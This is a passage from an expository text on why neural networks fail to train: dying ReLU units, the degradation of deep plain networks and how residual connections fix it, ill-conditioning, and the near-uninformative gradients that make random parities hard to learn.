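| 2 | 87% | about 88% | 92% |
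| 3 | 51% | about 60% | 70% |
| 5 | 6% | over 10% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.008% | under 1% | 0.9% |

The upper bound is too high because it follows only one input value. Without biases, a network with a single input x treats all positive values alike and all negative values alike, so it is born dead only if it blocks both. Rister and Rubin (2020) point out in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* that the formula is exact for a single input value, so it also gives the average share of inputs that a random network blocks. With ten layers of width 5, about a quarter of inputs are blocked on average, even though most such networks are not born dead.

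The risk of being born dead falls so quickly with width that it is negligible in networks of ordinary size. A 1,000-layer network needs only 17 units per layer to keep the risk below 1%, and for ten layers of 1,000 units it is less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. At a width of 1,000, a network would need around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ layers before it was likely to be born dead. The difficulty of training wide, deep networks must therefore have other causes, although Lu and colleagues suggest that their theorem explains why very deep networks are hard to train.

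Extra layers therefore hurt training on this target, but extra units helped. In *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, Shin and Karniadakis (2019) trained networks with a single hidden layer to fit |x| at ten points between −1 and 1. With two hidden units, one of five runs reached zero training error, and with ten units, all five did.

Part of the reason is that both units are needed, and a random bias can make either of them dead at the start. On this interval, a unit is dead if its bias is negative and larger in magnitude than its weight, which happens with probability 1/4. The probability that neither unit is dead is (3/4)², so about 44% of the two-unit networks cannot learn |x|. Wider networks have spare units. Starting all biases at zero prevents units from being dead at the start but places every unit's bend at x = 0. When Shin and Karniadakis trained a 500-unit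 network with zero initial biases on a sum of two sine waves, it fitted well near zero and poorly further away.

### Dead units in wide networks

A wide network almost never loses a whole layer at the start, but it can lose many individual units. Whether those units can recover depends partly on their own weights. Shin and Karniadakis call a dead unit *tentatively dead* if some change in the activations of the layer below would revive it, and *permanently dead* if no such change could. ReLU activations are never negative, so a unit above the first hidden layer is permanently dead if its incoming weights and bias are all zero or negative.

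If weights and biases are drawn at random from a distribution symmetric about zero, a unit with N inputs has all its weights and its bias negative with probability $2^{-(N+1)}$. In a wide network, nearly every dead unit above the first hidden layer is therefore only tentatively dead at the start. Such a unit can revive, but this is unlikely, because training changes the layers below to reduce the loss through the units that are still active and revives a dead unit only by chance.

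*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) reports counts of dead units during the training of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The number jumped early in training, and few units recovered later. A higher learning rate killed more of the 3,904 units in the convolutional layers. Smaller batches, which make the gradient noisier, also increased the share of dead units.

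Dufort-Labbé and colleagues explain this by an asymmetry between active and dead units. Noisy updates keep moving an active unit's weights, and a large step can make its preactivations negative on all the data. The updates then stop, so nothing pushes the unit back. They tested the idea on small networks by replacing the gradient with random noise. When the noise had the same structure as gradient noise, which is zero for dead units, about as many units died as in normal training. Far fewer died with Gaussian noise, which also moves the weights of dead units.

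Units that are only rarely active can look dead when they are in fact learning slowly. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, analysed a simplified model of one unit. Near the solution, each step multiplies the error in most directions by

$$1-\eta\,P(\text{active}),$$

where η is the learning rate. A unit that is active on 5% of examples therefore learns about ten times more slowly than one that is active on half of them.

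A network can lose many of its units and still perform well. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues encouraged units to die in a 50-layer classifier while training it on ImageNet, and removed them as they died. The network was 71.5% accurate after losing 62% of its units, compared with 75.0% for the full network.

### Inputs that lie far from zero

Units can also die because of the inputs they receive. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, studied this in agents that learn Atari games from the score. The first three layers of each agent, the encoder, kept their random initial weights. They turned the screen into 3,136 numbers, which fed a trained layer of 64 ReLU units. After 50 million steps of Pong, only 3 to 6 of the 64 units were alive, meaning that their preactivation was positive on at least 1% of a saved set of screens.

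Let μ be the mean of a layer's inputs. If the bias is zero, a unit's preactivation has two parts:

$$w\cdot x=w\cdot\mu+w\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The part containing only μ is the same for every example. If it is negative enough, the varying part can never bring the preactivation above zero, and the unit is dead. Norton defines the "offset" as the length of μ divided by the spread of the inputs (the square root of their total variance).

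Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, had already derived how this ratio, γ, determines the share of units that are dead at the start. Across randomly initialised units, the constant part has a standard deviation proportional to the length of μ. The varying part is proportional to the spread, and its largest value among n examples is about C standard deviations. A unit is dead when the constant part is too negative for even that value to overcome, so

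$$P(\text{dead})=\Phi(-C/\gamma),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 examples. The formula gives 0.001% at an offset of 1, 8% at an offset of 3, and 44% at 27.5, the median after random encoders in Pong. It never exceeds 50%, because for every unit that is always off there is, on average, one that is always on.

In Pong, more than 90% of the units ended up dead, so if the formula applies there, many of them died during training. Norton could not measure what share of the agents' units died this way. In a separate test on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite another network's activations as combinations of learned features, most of the units that ended up dead at high offsets had been alive at the start.

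Pong has a large offset because most of its screen is a bright background that never changes, and a random encoder roughly preserves that offset. Norton lowered the offset to about 0.7 by centring, which means subtracting the average screen from every screen. This raised the number of live units to between 59 and 63. The agents with centring reached a training score of 18, out of a possible 21, within 5 million steps, while none of the agents without it reached that score in 50 million.

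The additional live units may not have caused the faster learning. In Breakout, centring also kept more units alive, but average scores did not clearly improve. When Norton instead divided the layer's learning rate by 49, between 36 and 46 units survived in Breakout, compared with 9 to 26 normally, but the agents scored lower. The smaller learning rate may have slowed their learning. In an earlier study, Norton's Pong agents reached expert play with only 3 to 8 live units, after much longer training.

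Centring the screens also reduces the magnitude of the layer's inputs, so each training step moves the preactivations less. The agent experiments do not separate this effect from that of removing the offset. In the autoencoder tests, which kept the magnitude fixed, the share of dead units still rose with the offset. Most comparisons between agents also rely on one run per encoder and setting.

Simon and colleagues found that centring an autoencoder's inputs can help more than adding units. On activations from ESM3, a protein model, an autoencoder with 2,048 units and centred inputs captured 100 known biological concepts, while one with 8,192 units and no centring captured 73.

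In principle, training can remove the offset on its own, because the autoencoders subtract a learned bias, shared by all units, from their inputs. This bias still receives a gradient through the active units, so it can gradually revive the dead ones. But on synthetic data with an offset of 30 or more, 75–90% of units were still dead after two million steps. An ordinary layer has no such shared bias, and a dead unit's own bias gets no gradient.

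### Leaky ReLU and asymmetric initialisation

Leaky ReLU is an activation function that outputs z when the preactivation z is positive and αz otherwise, where α is a small positive number such as 0.05. Its slope is never zero, so no unit is completely dead, and a network with random weights almost certainly does not compute a constant function.

The signal can still become very weak. In the ten-layer network of width 2, both preactivations in a hidden layer are negative for a given input with probability 1/4, so this happens in about two of the nine hidden layers on average. With α = 0.05, two such layers weaken the signal by a factor of 400. In *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026) proved that neither He initialisation nor orthogonal weights guarantee stable activations in deep, narrow leaky ReLU networks. They propose choosing the initial weights so that the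 average growth rate per layer is zero.

Leaky ReLU also adds a number to choose, and the benefit may be small. Douglas and Yu note that the original results with leaky ReLU differed little from those with ordinary ReLU. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues call leaky units that only operate on the shallow side "almost dead", and were able to remove them much as they removed dead ReLU units.

Lu and colleagues kept ReLU and changed the initial weights. For each unit after the first layer, they pick either one incoming weight or the bias at random and draw it from a distribution of positive numbers. The rest still come from a normal distribution with mean zero. The layer's inputs are never negative, so one positive weight makes the unit more likely to be on.

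| Initialisation | Born dead (simulated) | Collapsed after training | Half-trained | Recovered \|x\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | about 88% | 93.6% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Asymmetric | about 22% | 40.3% | 22.4% | 37.3% |

Asymmetric weights also helped networks that started alive. About 48% of these recovered |x|, compared with about 18% under He initialisation. But most runs still failed, and the probability of being born dead still tends to 1 as depth increases. On MNIST digits, the method improved accuracy in a 50-layer network of width 10 but made little difference in a two-layer network of width 1,024.

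*Optimized Weight Initialization on the Stiefel Manifold for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes initial weights that push preactivations further above zero with depth, which reduces the number of dying units but makes the ReLUs act almost like the identity function. If every unit were active on every input, the whole network would compute a linear function plus a constant, which cannot represent |x|, so training would have to make some units inactive on some inputs.

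Rister and Rubin argue that common design features already reduce the problem. Batch normalisation centres each unit's preactivations over a batch, so unless they are all equal, some are positive before the learned shift is applied. Residual connections let the signal reach the output even when every unit in a layer is off.

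## Deeper networks with higher training error than shallower ones

In networks of ordinary width, a whole layer is almost never dead at the start of training, yet adding layers can still make training worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) compared image classifiers that differed only in depth and found that the deeper ones had higher error even on their training images. They called this the *degradation problem*.

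### Plain networks of increasing depth

He and colleagues' "plain" networks were stacks of convolutional layers, in which each unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer below and units at different positions share weights. All used ReLUs, batch normalisation and He initialisation. They trained plain networks of 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10 for 64,000 steps each. Training error rose with depth, and the 56-layer network had higher training and test errors than the 20-layer one. They plotted these errors without tabulating them, but reported that a 110-layer plain network had an error above 60%.

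On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the 18-layer network had a validation error of 27.94% and the 34-layer network had one of 28.54%. That gap is small, but the 34-layer network also had a higher training error throughout training. Overfitting would have given the larger network a lower training error.

*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports training losses for simplified networks on CIFAR-10. After the same number of passes through the data, the average loss was 0.13 with 32 plain layers and 0.46 with 44. The 44-layer network trained only with a learning rate ten times lower, so smaller steps may account for some of the difference.

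### Why the deeper network could have done at least as well

Kaiming He and colleagues argue that the 34-layer network's best possible training error cannot be higher than that of the trained 18-layer network. Someone could copy the 18-layer network's weights into the 34-layer one and set the 16 extra layers to the identity function, so that each passes its input on unchanged. The deeper network would then give the same outputs and have the same training error.

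Setting a layer to the identity by hand is easy. Each unit in a convolutional layer gets a weight of 1 on the matching unit below and 0 on everything else, and the ReLU passes the copy unchanged, as in the deep networks that compute |x|. Batch normalisation complicates this slightly because its averages vary from batch to batch during training, but a finished network normalises with fixed averages, and the learned scale and shift can undo that normalisation exactly.

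So the gap comes from the optimiser, not from a lack of capacity. The gap remained when He and colleagues trained for three times as many steps.

### Residual connections

Their remedy was to add the input of every two layers to the output of those layers. Leaving out biases and normalisation, the resulting block computes

$$y=F(x)+x,\qquad F(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x),$$

followed by another ReLU. If the weights in F are zero, the block is the identity. A plain block has to find a particular nonzero setting to achieve the same thing. He and colleagues' hypothesis was that useful layers change their input only slightly, in which case a small correction is easier to learn than a whole new function.

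The connection adds no weights, so the plain and residual networks in this table have the same number of parameters.

| Layers | Plain, ImageNet validation error | Residual, ImageNet validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The 18-layer residual network was no more accurate than the plain one, but it learned faster. The 34-layer residual network had a considerably lower training error than the 18-layer one, so adding layers now helped. Residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers brought the validation error down to 22.85%, 21.75% and 21.43%. The hypothesis also fit measurements on CIFAR-10, where the outputs of individual layers varied less in residual networks than in plain ones, and less still in deeper residual networks.

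On CIFAR-10, test error fell from 8.75% with 20 residual layers to 6.43% with 110. A 1,202-layer network also trained well, reaching a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting. A follow-up, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), found that 1,000-layer networks train easily and gain accuracy if nothing interrupts the path that carries the input forward. Residual connections are now standard in convolutional networks and transformers, according to *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), although networks that use them can still lose plasticity later.

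### Were vanishing gradients to blame?

Textbooks often attribute the higher training error of deeper networks to vanishing gradients. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) illustrates this with 30-layer sigmoid networks. Without residual connections, the gradient at the first layer is 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ times the gradient at the last. With them, the two are about equal. A residual block computes x + F(x), so its derivative is the identity plus the derivative of F, and the error signal gets through even when F contributes almost nothing.

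The plain networks that He and colleagues trained did not have vanishing gradients, so residual connections must have helped them in some other way. Batch normalisation kept the activations varying from layer to layer, and He and colleagues checked that the gradients had "healthy norms". The 34-layer plain network also reached a respectable accuracy, which would be odd if its lower layers had received no signal.

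Batch normalisation may instead make gradients explode. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, proved that in very wide, fully connected plain networks it makes the gradients at initialisation grow exponentially with depth, whatever the activation function or the scale of the weights. Very deep networks of this type do not train. In shallower ones, a single training step evens out the gradients enough for the network to learn, so the result need not conflict with what He and colleagues measured.

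Researchers still dispute why batch normalisation helps. Ioffe and Szegedy originally proposed that it stabilises the distribution of each layer's inputs. Yang and colleagues list later explanations in which it smooths the loss surface or permits larger learning rates.

Kaiming He and colleagues conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) showed that this can happen in a much simpler model, whose output depends on the product of k single weights. The number of steps can grow exponentially with k even when the loss has no bad local minima. If 50 weights all equal 0.5, the slope with respect to any one of them contains the product of the other 49, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. A slope that small is a vanishing gradient, so this result does not explain slow learning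 in networks whose gradients are healthy.

### Gradients that disagree

A gradient that neither vanishes nor explodes can still be of little use. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) compares a unit's gradients for two different inputs. Suppose that in each layer of N ReLUs, half of the units are active on any one input and a quarter are active on both. He initialisation keeps the variance of the gradient constant across layers, but each layer multiplies the covariance between the two inputs' gradients by N/4 × 2/N = ½, where 2/N is the variance of the weights.

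Gradients do not shrink over L layers, but the correlation between gradients for different examples falls to $1/2^L$, or about one in a million at 20 layers. The gradients therefore largely cancel when averaged over a batch. In residual networks with batch normalisation, the correlation falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$, so it is about 0.1 at 100 layers.

In a random plain network without batch normalisation, the units in the 50th layer were either always on, and so effectively linear, or always off. With batch normalisation, most units were active on about half of the inputs. In this account, that change puts far more of the network to use but also makes the gradients so dissimilar.

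To test whether this matters for training, Balduzzi and colleagues built networks that start out linear. They replaced each ReLU with a pair, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and gave the two opposite outgoing weights:

$$W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=Wx.$$

A linear function has the same gradient at every input, so the gradients don't shatter at the start, and training can later make the two sets of weights differ. Plain networks of up to 198 layers with this initialisation did about as well on CIFAR-10 as residual networks. An ordinary 198-layer ReLU network did worse than a linear classifier, which gets 40% right. This is not quite a clean test, because the new initial weights were also orthogonal, which helps deep linear networks on its own, and the experiment compared test accuracy, not training error.

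Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, instead attribute the higher training error to flat regions of the loss. If a unit's incoming weights are all zero, its outgoing weights have no effect. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. In both cases, weights can change in some directions without changing the loss, and learning is slow nearby. A residual connection gives each unit a distinct input, which keeps units active and distinguishable.

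They trained 100 plain networks of 30 hidden layers from different random starts, and the ten that learned worst were closer to these flat regions than the ten that learned best. Pulling each unit's bias towards its own random target, which also makes units differ, improved plain networks, whereas pulling all biases towards zero did not. But residual networks remained clearly better, and the gradients in these plain networks did shrink towards the lower layers, so the flat regions were not their only problem.

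Orhan and Pitkow also argue that skip connections must do more than provide a good starting point. They subtracted the identity matrix from a residual network's initial weights, intending to cancel the connections, and performance suffered only slightly. This would cancel them in a linear network, but with ReLU the layer computes ReLU(Wx − x) + x, which equals the larger of Wx and x for each unit, so the input still gets through. This weakens the experiment as evidence for their argument.

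Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, plotted the loss around trained networks along two random directions. As depth increased from 20 to 110 layers, the surface went from nearly convex to chaotic in networks without residual connections but stayed smooth in networks with them. The plots cover only two of a great many directions, near where training ended, so they illustrate the training difficulty more than they explain it.

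### The condition number

Even a perfectly smooth, convex loss can be slow to minimise. Consider

$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12\,(100a^2+b^2),$$

which has its minimum at a = b = 0. The curvature is 100 along a and 1 along b. Their ratio, 100, is the *condition number*. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

$$a\leftarrow(1-100\eta)\,a,\qquad b\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,b.$$

If η is above 0.02, a grows with every step and training diverges. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate for both directions. At η = 0.01, a reaches zero in one step, but b shrinks by only 1% per step and needs about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its initial value. If the curvature along a were 10,000, the learning rate would have to be a hundred times smaller and b would need about 46,000 steps.

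A change of variables removes the problem. Substituting b = 10c turns the loss into ½(100a² + 100c²), and gradient descent on a and c then reaches the minimum in one step. The set of possible solutions is the same. This is called preconditioning, and He and colleagues suggested that residual connections do something similar.

*Demystifying ResNet* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2016) made this idea precise for residual networks whose weights are all zero. If each connection skips two layers, the loss changes only when both layers of the same block change, because changing one layer's weights has no effect while the other's are zero. The curvatures come in identical sets, one per block, so adding blocks does not alter the condition number. If each connection skips a single layer, the condition number tends to grow without limit as the network deepens. This agrees with He and colleagues, who saw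 no advantage from single-layer blocks.

For blocks of three or more layers, the theory predicts that the loss is so flat around the starting point that gradient descent has difficulty leaving it. Yet the 50-, 101- and 152-layer networks that gave He and colleagues their best ImageNet results all use three-layer blocks. The theory may not describe these networks, because they start from random weights and it assumes a start from zero.

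### Encoding a curve

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a task where the condition number can be calculated and its effect is plain to see. The input is the height of a curve at n = 100 evenly spaced points. The curve consists of straight segments and bends at three of the points. The output is a list of 100 numbers giving the change of slope at each point, which is zero except at the bends. The right answer has a simple formula, because the change of slope at point t is

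$$f(t-1)-2f(t)+f(t+1).$$

One linear layer can compute this exactly. There is no activation function to saturate, and the loss is convex, so gradient descent with a suitable learning rate is certain to converge. They compared three ways of learning the formula:

| Model | Weights to learn | Condition number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer | 10,000 | at least of order n³·⁵ | Very slow, with clear errors at the bends |
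| Convolution | 3 | of order n³ | Faster |
| Convolution with rescaled inputs | 3 | about 1 | Quick and extremely accurate |

For 100 points, the condition number of the fully connected layer is roughly 130 million. Their theorem implies that gradient descent needs at least half that many steps, about 65 million, before the weights are close to the solution in every direction, but their plots end at 50,000 steps.

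The numbers are so large because neighbouring heights on a curve are nearly equal. The sum of three neighbours is typically of order n, so its square is of order n². The combination in the formula is zero except at the bends, and its average square is only of order 1/n. The ratio of these squares is therefore of order n³. As a result, gradient descent quickly learns how the output depends on the curve's overall height, which is irrelevant, but learns very slowly how it depends on the bending.

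To rescale the inputs, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated the 3-by-3 matrix C of average products of neighbouring heights and multiplied each group of three heights by $C^{-1/2}$. The inputs then vary equally in all directions, and the number of steps no longer depends on n. The convolution makes this practical, since a fully connected layer would require estimating and inverting a 100-by-100 matrix.

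All three models can represent the solution, but the one that can represent the most functions is the slowest to find it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tried a deeper network with ReLUs, which compressed the curve to six numbers and then reconstructed it. Six numbers are enough to describe the three bends, but the reconstructions still missed the fine detail at the bends. This network had to learn its own code for the curve, which is harder than applying a fixed formula, so its errors may not be due to conditioning alone.

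## Parity and multiplication: solutions that exist but training does not find

Gradient descent is slow to learn to encode a curve, but it does approach the solution. On some other targets, of which parity is the standard example, it makes no measurable progress because the gradient is almost the same whichever target produced the labels.

### Random parity

The input is a list of d bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Someone picks a subset of the positions at random and keeps it secret. The label is +1 if the number of ones at those positions is even and −1 if it is odd. If v* is a list with a 1 at each chosen position and a 0 elsewhere, then

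$$y=(-1)^{v^*\cdot x}.$$

For example, if the chosen positions are 1, 3 and 4, the input 10110 has ones in all three, so its label is −1. There are $2^d$ possible subsets, and the network has to learn the right one from labelled examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried this with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units. They also proved that about 3d/2 units can represent any parity, using the triangular bumps familiar from universal approximation. Each unit gets v* as its incoming weights, so that v*·x is the number s of ones that count. For each even number 2i, three units compute

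$$\max(0,\,s-2i+\tfrac12)-2\max(0,\,s-2i)+\max(0,\,s-2i-\tfrac12),$$

which is ½ when s equals 2i and 0 at every other whole number. Adding up these bumps, multiplying by 4 and subtracting 1 gives the label exactly. For 30 bits, this takes fewer than 50 of the 300 units.

Training did not find such weights. Accuracy after a given number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the network did not beat guessing within a reasonable training time.

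### How little the gradient depends on the target

Let H be the set of candidate targets, |H| their number, and $\nabla F_h(w)$ the gradient at weights w, averaged over all inputs, when the target is h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the gradient's variance across targets satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_h\Big\|\nabla F_h(w)-\mathbb{E}_{h'}\nabla F_{h'}(w)\Big\|^2\le\frac{G(w)^2}{|H|}.$$

The theorem has three assumptions:

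- The targets are uncorrelated: for any two of them, the average of h(x)h′(x) over the inputs is zero. The average of h(x)² is at most 1. Parities of uniformly random bits qualify, because the product of two different parities is itself a parity (of the positions that belong to exactly one of the two subsets), and it is +1 as often as −1.
- The network's output is differentiable with respect to the weights, and the mean squared length of that derivative is at most G². G therefore measures how strongly the output responds to changes in the weights.
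- The loss is half the squared error, or else a function of output times label whose slope never exceeds 1 in size, with labels of ±1. The experiment used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − output × label), which qualifies.

The proof is short for the squared error. If p(x) is the network's output and g(x) is its derivative with respect to the weights, then

$$\nabla F_h=\mathbb{E}_x[p(x)\,g(x)]-\mathbb{E}_x[h(x)\,g(x)].$$

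The first term is the same for every target, and the second is the correlation between the target and g. No function can correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated targets, because its squared correlations with them add up to at most its mean square. Summed over all the weights, the mean square of g is at most G², so the squared correlations for the average target add up to at most G²/|H|.

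The square root of this bound is the typical size of the part of the gradient that depends on the target.

| Candidate targets | Number of targets | Target-dependent part, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any subset of 10 bits | 1,024 | G/32 |
| Any 3 of 30 bits | 4,060 | G/64 |
| Any subset of 30 bits | 1.07 billion | about G/33,000 |
| Any subset of 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about G/10¹⁵ |

The rest of the gradient is the first term, which can be large but doesn't help find the subset. It is the gradient of half the mean squared output, so following it only shrinks the predictions towards zero, which is the best guess without any information about the target.

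In practice, an optimiser estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, with a random error of roughly G/√B. To reduce this error to the size of the target-dependent part, the batch needs about $2^d$ examples, as many as there are possible inputs. For 30-bit inputs, that is about a billion examples per step.

The variance bound alone does not prove that training fails. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) restates a result by Ohad Shamir that supplies the missing step. If the variance is at most δ³ at all weights, then errors smaller than δ can be added to the gradients so that, for most targets, the weights remain independent of the target for a number of steps proportional to 1/δ. For 300 bits and G = 1, 1/δ is about 10³⁰. For 30 bits it is only about 1,000, so the result does not prove that the 30-bit experiment had to fail. *Transformers Provably Solve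 Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) adds that guarantees of this type hold only for certain adversarially chosen errors. Sampling noise probably better explains the 30-bit failure.

### Why extra width does not help

The theorem applies to any architecture. Adding units may increase G, but it also increases the target-independent part of the gradient and the sampling noise. The bound would restrict training little only if G² were about as large as the number of targets.

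A network can make the problem easy by brute force if it has one fixed feature for every possible parity and trains only the outgoing weights. G² is then exactly $2^d$, but 30 bits require about a billion features. If the parity is known to depend on only three of those bits, 4,060 features are enough. Abbe and Sandon use this construction in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) to argue that gradient descent can learn parities of any fixed number of bits.

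Training can fail even when no unit is saturated or dead. Every ReLU may be active on half of the inputs and, with a slope of 1 on those inputs, pass the error signal back at full strength. Training on parity fails because different examples' contributions to the gradient almost cancel when averaged, whereas the staircase unit failed because its slope was zero.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that local minima are not the cause. Furman and colleagues give a supporting example, though not with an ordinary network. They arrange small tables of numbers in a tree that can compute the parity of all n bits, and prove that its loss has no bad local minima of a certain minimum-norm kind. If every table entry is ½, however, the tree gives even odds for every input. Some paths from there lower the loss, but at first it falls only as the (n/2)th power of the distance moved. With 30 bits, a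 move of 0.1 therefore changes the loss by something like 0.1¹⁵.

### Gaussian elimination and statistical queries

Ordinary algebra solves the same problem easily. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, each example is a linear equation in the d unknown entries of v*. If labels are written as 0 for even and 1 for odd, adding two inputs bit by bit and adding their labels gives another correct example. Gaussian elimination combines examples this way until it has an input with a single 1, whose label is 1 if that position is in the subset and 0 if it is not. According to Kim and Suzuki, this takes on the order of d examples and d³ steps. For 30 bits, d³ is 27,000.

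Elimination works because it compares individual examples, whereas a gradient averages over them. Algorithms that receive only approximate averages over the data, such as the average of the first bit, are called *statistical-query* algorithms, and they cannot learn parities efficiently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a proof that gradient methods with approximate gradients are statistical-query algorithms.

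The contrast holds only when the labels are clean. If some labels are flipped at random, researchers believe parity is hard for every algorithm (*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, 2026).

When the training set is small, a network can fit it and still fail to generalise. Abbe and Sandon's 2018 paper describes training a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on 1,000 images of a 13-by-13 grid with random black squares. The label was the parity of the number of black squares. The network fitted the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Many different functions agree with the labels on so few examples, and gradient descent found one that was not parity. With enough examples to rule out the other functions, the network could reach low training error only by learning parity, and the optimisation problem would appear.

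### Conditions that make parity learnable

The theorem averages over randomly chosen targets, so it implies little about a parity known in advance. Someone who knows the subset can set the weights by hand. Architecture can also help with a fixed parity. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that an LSTM can learn the parity of all the bits. The LSTM applies the same weights at each step, so it only has to learn to flip a stored value whenever the input bit is 1.

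Networks can also learn subsets of a few bits from ordinary starting weights. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes earlier work by Barak and colleagues in which gradient descent gradually strengthens the weights from the relevant bits while accuracy stays flat, so even a long plateau may not mean that training has failed. Their guarantee requires a network width that does not depend on d, the number of input bits. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that standard fully connected networks need at least on the order of $d^{k-1}$ steps to learn a subset of k bits (k ≥ 2). Researchers have proved it under additional assumptions. For 30 input bits, the formula gives 900 steps when k is 3 and about 5 × 10²⁰ when k is 15, the average size of a random subset.

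More surprisingly, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can learn the parity of a random unknown subset of the inputs, whatever its size, if the initial weights are specially prepared. The preparation does not depend on the subset. It makes the training updates carry out another learning algorithm, such as one that solves linear equations. The same construction works for anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, and it tolerates some noise in the gradients.

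This does not contradict the variance theorem, because a gradient from one example can contain everything about that example, and the network can store it. Averaging over a large batch destroys this information. For batches of m examples and gradients with random noise of size σ, Abbe and Sandon proved that

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \frac12-\frac{J}{\sigma}\Big(\frac1m+C\Big)^{1/4}.$$

J is the total length of the gradient steps when the same network trains on random labels, and C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets, which is $2^{-d}$ for parities. When the batch size m is large, the last factor falls towards $2^{-d/4}$ and the error stays near ½ from any initial weights. When m = 1, the factor is above 1, so the bound rules out little.

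The result shows that neither the network nor single-example gradient descent makes parity impossible to learn. It has little practical use, because anyone who can prepare such weights could run the other algorithm directly. It also does not show that ordinary random weights would work.

The distribution of the inputs also matters. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) points out that with uniform bits, a parity is uncorrelated with every smaller set of its own bits, so finding some of the positions brings no benefit until the network has found them all. If instead each bit is 1 only 10% of the time, and 0 and 1 are written as +1 and −1, each bit has a mean of 0.8. For a parity of 15 bits, the average product of the label and a single bit is then 0.8¹⁴, or 0.044, if the bit belongs to the subset, and 0.8¹⁶, or 0.028, if it does not, so the gradient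 can favour the relevant bits one at a time.

Takhanov's bound generalizes the dependence on inputs. One term measures how close to independent a random target's values are at two different inputs, and another grows with the probability that two randomly drawn inputs are identical. The bound is looser when the inputs come from a narrow distribution, so the gradient may be informative, but this does not guarantee that training succeeds.

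Takhanov's evidence comes from a problem related to parity that is used in cryptography. The label is a sum of products of secret numbers and input numbers, modulo a prime q, sometimes with noise added. Noise-free parity is the case q = 2. For typical cryptographic sizes and uniform inputs, the bound contains a factor of about 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. He reproduces results from an earlier attack on secrets with 50 entries, most of them zero. The trained model recovered the whole secret when the inputs covered 40% of their range. At 65%, it recovered around 80% of the entries, which is little better than guessing that every entry is zero.

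### Training the parts separately

Another remedy is to keep the inputs the same but add targets for intermediate results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested it on groups of k images. Each image was 28 pixels square and showed one straight line. Each group's label indicated whether the number of lines sloping one way was even or odd. One convolutional network gave each image a score, and a second network combined the k scores into an answer.

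In *end-to-end* training, the only target was the group's label, while *decomposed* training also gave the first network the correct slope for each image. End-to-end training worked for one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 steps. Decomposed training reached a good solution within 2,500 steps at every group size tested.

Each part was easy to learn on its own. The trouble with end-to-end training is that the group's label says nothing about one image's slope unless the other slopes are known. In an idealised version with normally distributed inputs of dimension d, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the target-dependent variance of the gradient is at most G² times a quantity of order

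$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{d}}\right)^{k},$$

which falls quickly as k grows. They also measured the ratio of signal to noise in the actual network and found that it became extremely small from k = 3. That measurement covers only one layer at the start of training, but it fits the point at which training began to fail. Gülçehre and Bengio had earlier seen similar failures in a similar task and attributed them to local minima.

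Extra labels can also help without changing the average gradient. In a second experiment, each input had k "stocks", one of which always rose while the others rose or fell at random. The network had to decide how to divide money among them. One version learned from the results of all k stocks, and the other from a label identifying the stock that always rose. Both have the same expected gradient, but near a random start the first version's gradient has about k times the variance. For large k, the first version could not match the second in a reasonable time.

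### Parity with written steps

Language models often write a *chain of thought*, a series of steps, before they answer. Kim and Suzuki studied how training on such steps affects the ability of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, to learn parity. They split a parity of k bits into a tree of two-bit parities. For eight bits, the first four steps combine pairs of bits, the next two combine those results in pairs, and the last combines the remaining two into the answer.

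A one-layer transformer can provably learn any such parity in a single gradient step if the loss includes every intermediate result. The theorem requires somewhat more than d² examples and *teacher forcing*, in which the network receives the correct earlier results during training instead of its own.

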